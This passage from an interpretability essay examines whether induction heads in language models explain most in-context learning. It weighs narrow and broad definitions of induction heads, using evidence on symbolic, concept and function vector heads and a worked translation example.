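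The symbolic induction heads' scores correlated only weakly with prefix matching (0.13) but strongly with the function vector score (0.82). Yang, Campbell and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function vector heads are essentially the same. That may be too strong, because both scores measure what happens when a head's output is inserted into prompts for the same task, so they are bound to correlate somewhat. Function vector heads also contribute to tasks with quite different rules.

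A model can also complete these patterns without symbolic induction heads. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers on a version of the task with one example per prompt. The models learned to label roles, but then applied the rule by rotating the stored words within the residual stream so that the right one ended up where the output could use it. Even networks made only of MLPs, which have no attention heads, showed signs of using abstract roles. Completing a pattern by analogy is therefore weak evidence that a model has anything like an induction head.

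### The dilemma

These findings suggest an argument against the majority claim that doesn't depend on any one experiment:

1. Whether induction heads account for most in-context learning depends on which heads count.
2. If only heads that copy literal matches count, researchers can test the claim, and it does badly on tasks whose answers are not in the prompt.
3. If heads that match by resemblance also count, the claim fits more of the evidence, including translation and abstract patterns.
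4. But the hypothesis asks only that the things matched be similar "in some space", and any two things are similar in some space.
5. Any head that uses the context could then count as an induction head.
6. Attention heads are the only route by which earlier words can affect later predictions, so all in-context learning depends on heads that use the context.
7. The majority claim is therefore either false for many tasks or true by definition.

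The second premise is well supported only for few-shot tasks. Someone who measures in-context learning by the token-loss difference can accept the narrow definition and still claim that induction heads drive in-context learning.

The fourth premise is more reasonable than it looks. A head compares queries and keys in a space defined by its own weights, so whatever it attends to most is, by construction, the best match in that space.

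Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that illustrates the problem. They wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. Countries and their cities are similar in the residual stream, but the head's weights reverse this, so the foreign city becomes the better match. If "some space" can include the head's own space, this head also matches by similarity.

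Olsson and colleagues avoid the dilemma by defining induction heads narrowly and then claiming that the same heads also do more abstract work. That claim is empirical, and later evidence for it is mixed. Some heads do both, as the three examples show. But Feucht and colleagues found that the heads that copy tokens are mostly different from the heads that copy concepts. Symbolic induction heads also showed little correlation with prefix matching. A low correlation across all the heads in a model doesn't rule out a few heads that do both, but it makes the random-token test a poor way to find the heads that matter for abstract tasks.

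### A broad definition that could fail

The best reply to the dilemma is to accept a broad definition but make it more demanding. Luger and colleagues describe fuzzy induction as ordinary induction on features instead of tokens. Their clearest example is a head that helps end a line of verse. It attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query contains a feature for the sound at the end of the current line, and the key contains a feature for a line break after a similar sound. Only the matching is fuzzy, since the head then copies the line break just as a literal induction head would.

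A broad definition could require the same two steps of any head:

- **Matching:** the query describes the current text, and the key describes what came before the attended position, using a property that researchers can identify without looking at where the head attends.
- **Copying:** the head passes on what it finds at the attended position, in a form that the model also uses for that content elsewhere.

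If a head fits this definition, changing the property on the key side should move its attention, and changing the attended content should change its output to match. Kamath and colleagues' experiment with "Aunt Sally" comes close to testing the first prediction, and Feucht and colleagues tested the second by moving the outputs of concept induction heads between prompts.

This definition also excludes the head that picks out foreign cities, which fails the matching requirement, and anti-induction heads, which fail the copying requirement. Semantic induction heads don't qualify on the evidence so far, since nobody has shown that they match the current text to an earlier place. Symbolic induction heads might qualify if the role they pass on counts as content.

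Some heads remain hard to classify. Luger and colleagues also studied a head that helps Claude 3.5 Haiku answer multiple-choice questions. Much like an induction head, it copies what it attends to, but it attends to content that the model has marked as relevant, such as the correct answer. It does something similar when classifying sentiment and when following a dialogue. The researchers' best guess is that this is all one behaviour, though they say they can't describe it precisely enough to test. The head would fail the matching requirement as stated here, because being the correct answer is a property of the attended content, not of what came before it. If the requirement were loosened to accept "relevant" as a match, almost any head that retrieves information would count as an induction head.

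The stricter version makes the broad claim testable, but the test still has to be done. Researchers would need to classify the heads that matter in a large model by both requirements, remove those that meet both, and measure how much in-context learning is left. If most function vector heads match and copy in this sense, Yin and Steinhardt's experiments would support the broad majority claim, although they count against the narrow one.

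### Translation under both definitions

A prompt might contain a numbered list of French words, the second of which is "pomme de terre", followed by an English list that stops at "1. cat 2.". The next word should be "potato".

On the narrow definition, the head finds the earlier "2." in the French list, attends to the next token, the start of "pomme", and makes it more probable. That would repeat the French word instead of translating it, so the model must be using something else to translate. Consistent with this, Feucht and colleagues found that removing token induction heads from Llama-2-7B had little effect on translation in similar lists, so literal induction contributes little here.

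Under the broad definition, the head also detects that the text has reached the second item, but it attends to the end of "pomme de terre" and passes on the meaning of the whole phrase. Later layers can then express that meaning in English. Removing concept induction heads damaged translation, as expected under this account.

Feucht and colleagues also tested what information the heads pass on. They took the outputs of concept induction heads while the model was translating the word for "child" from Spanish into Italian, and inserted them into a prompt asking it to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model gave the Chinese word for "child". When they moved the outputs of function vector heads between other translation prompts, the model gave the same word in a different language. So even on the broad definition, induction supplies only the meaning in a translation,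 while function vector heads help determine the language.

The types of head partly overlap. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score also had the highest function vector score. Changing the word worked best with the outputs of about 80 heads, or 8% of the model's heads, which is many more than most removal experiments select. The separation between the two kinds of induction head was also weaker for single-token words, where token induction heads may also help with meaning. This could partly explain why Olsson and colleagues found a head that both copied random tokens and translated, since many of the words in their example are short and common.
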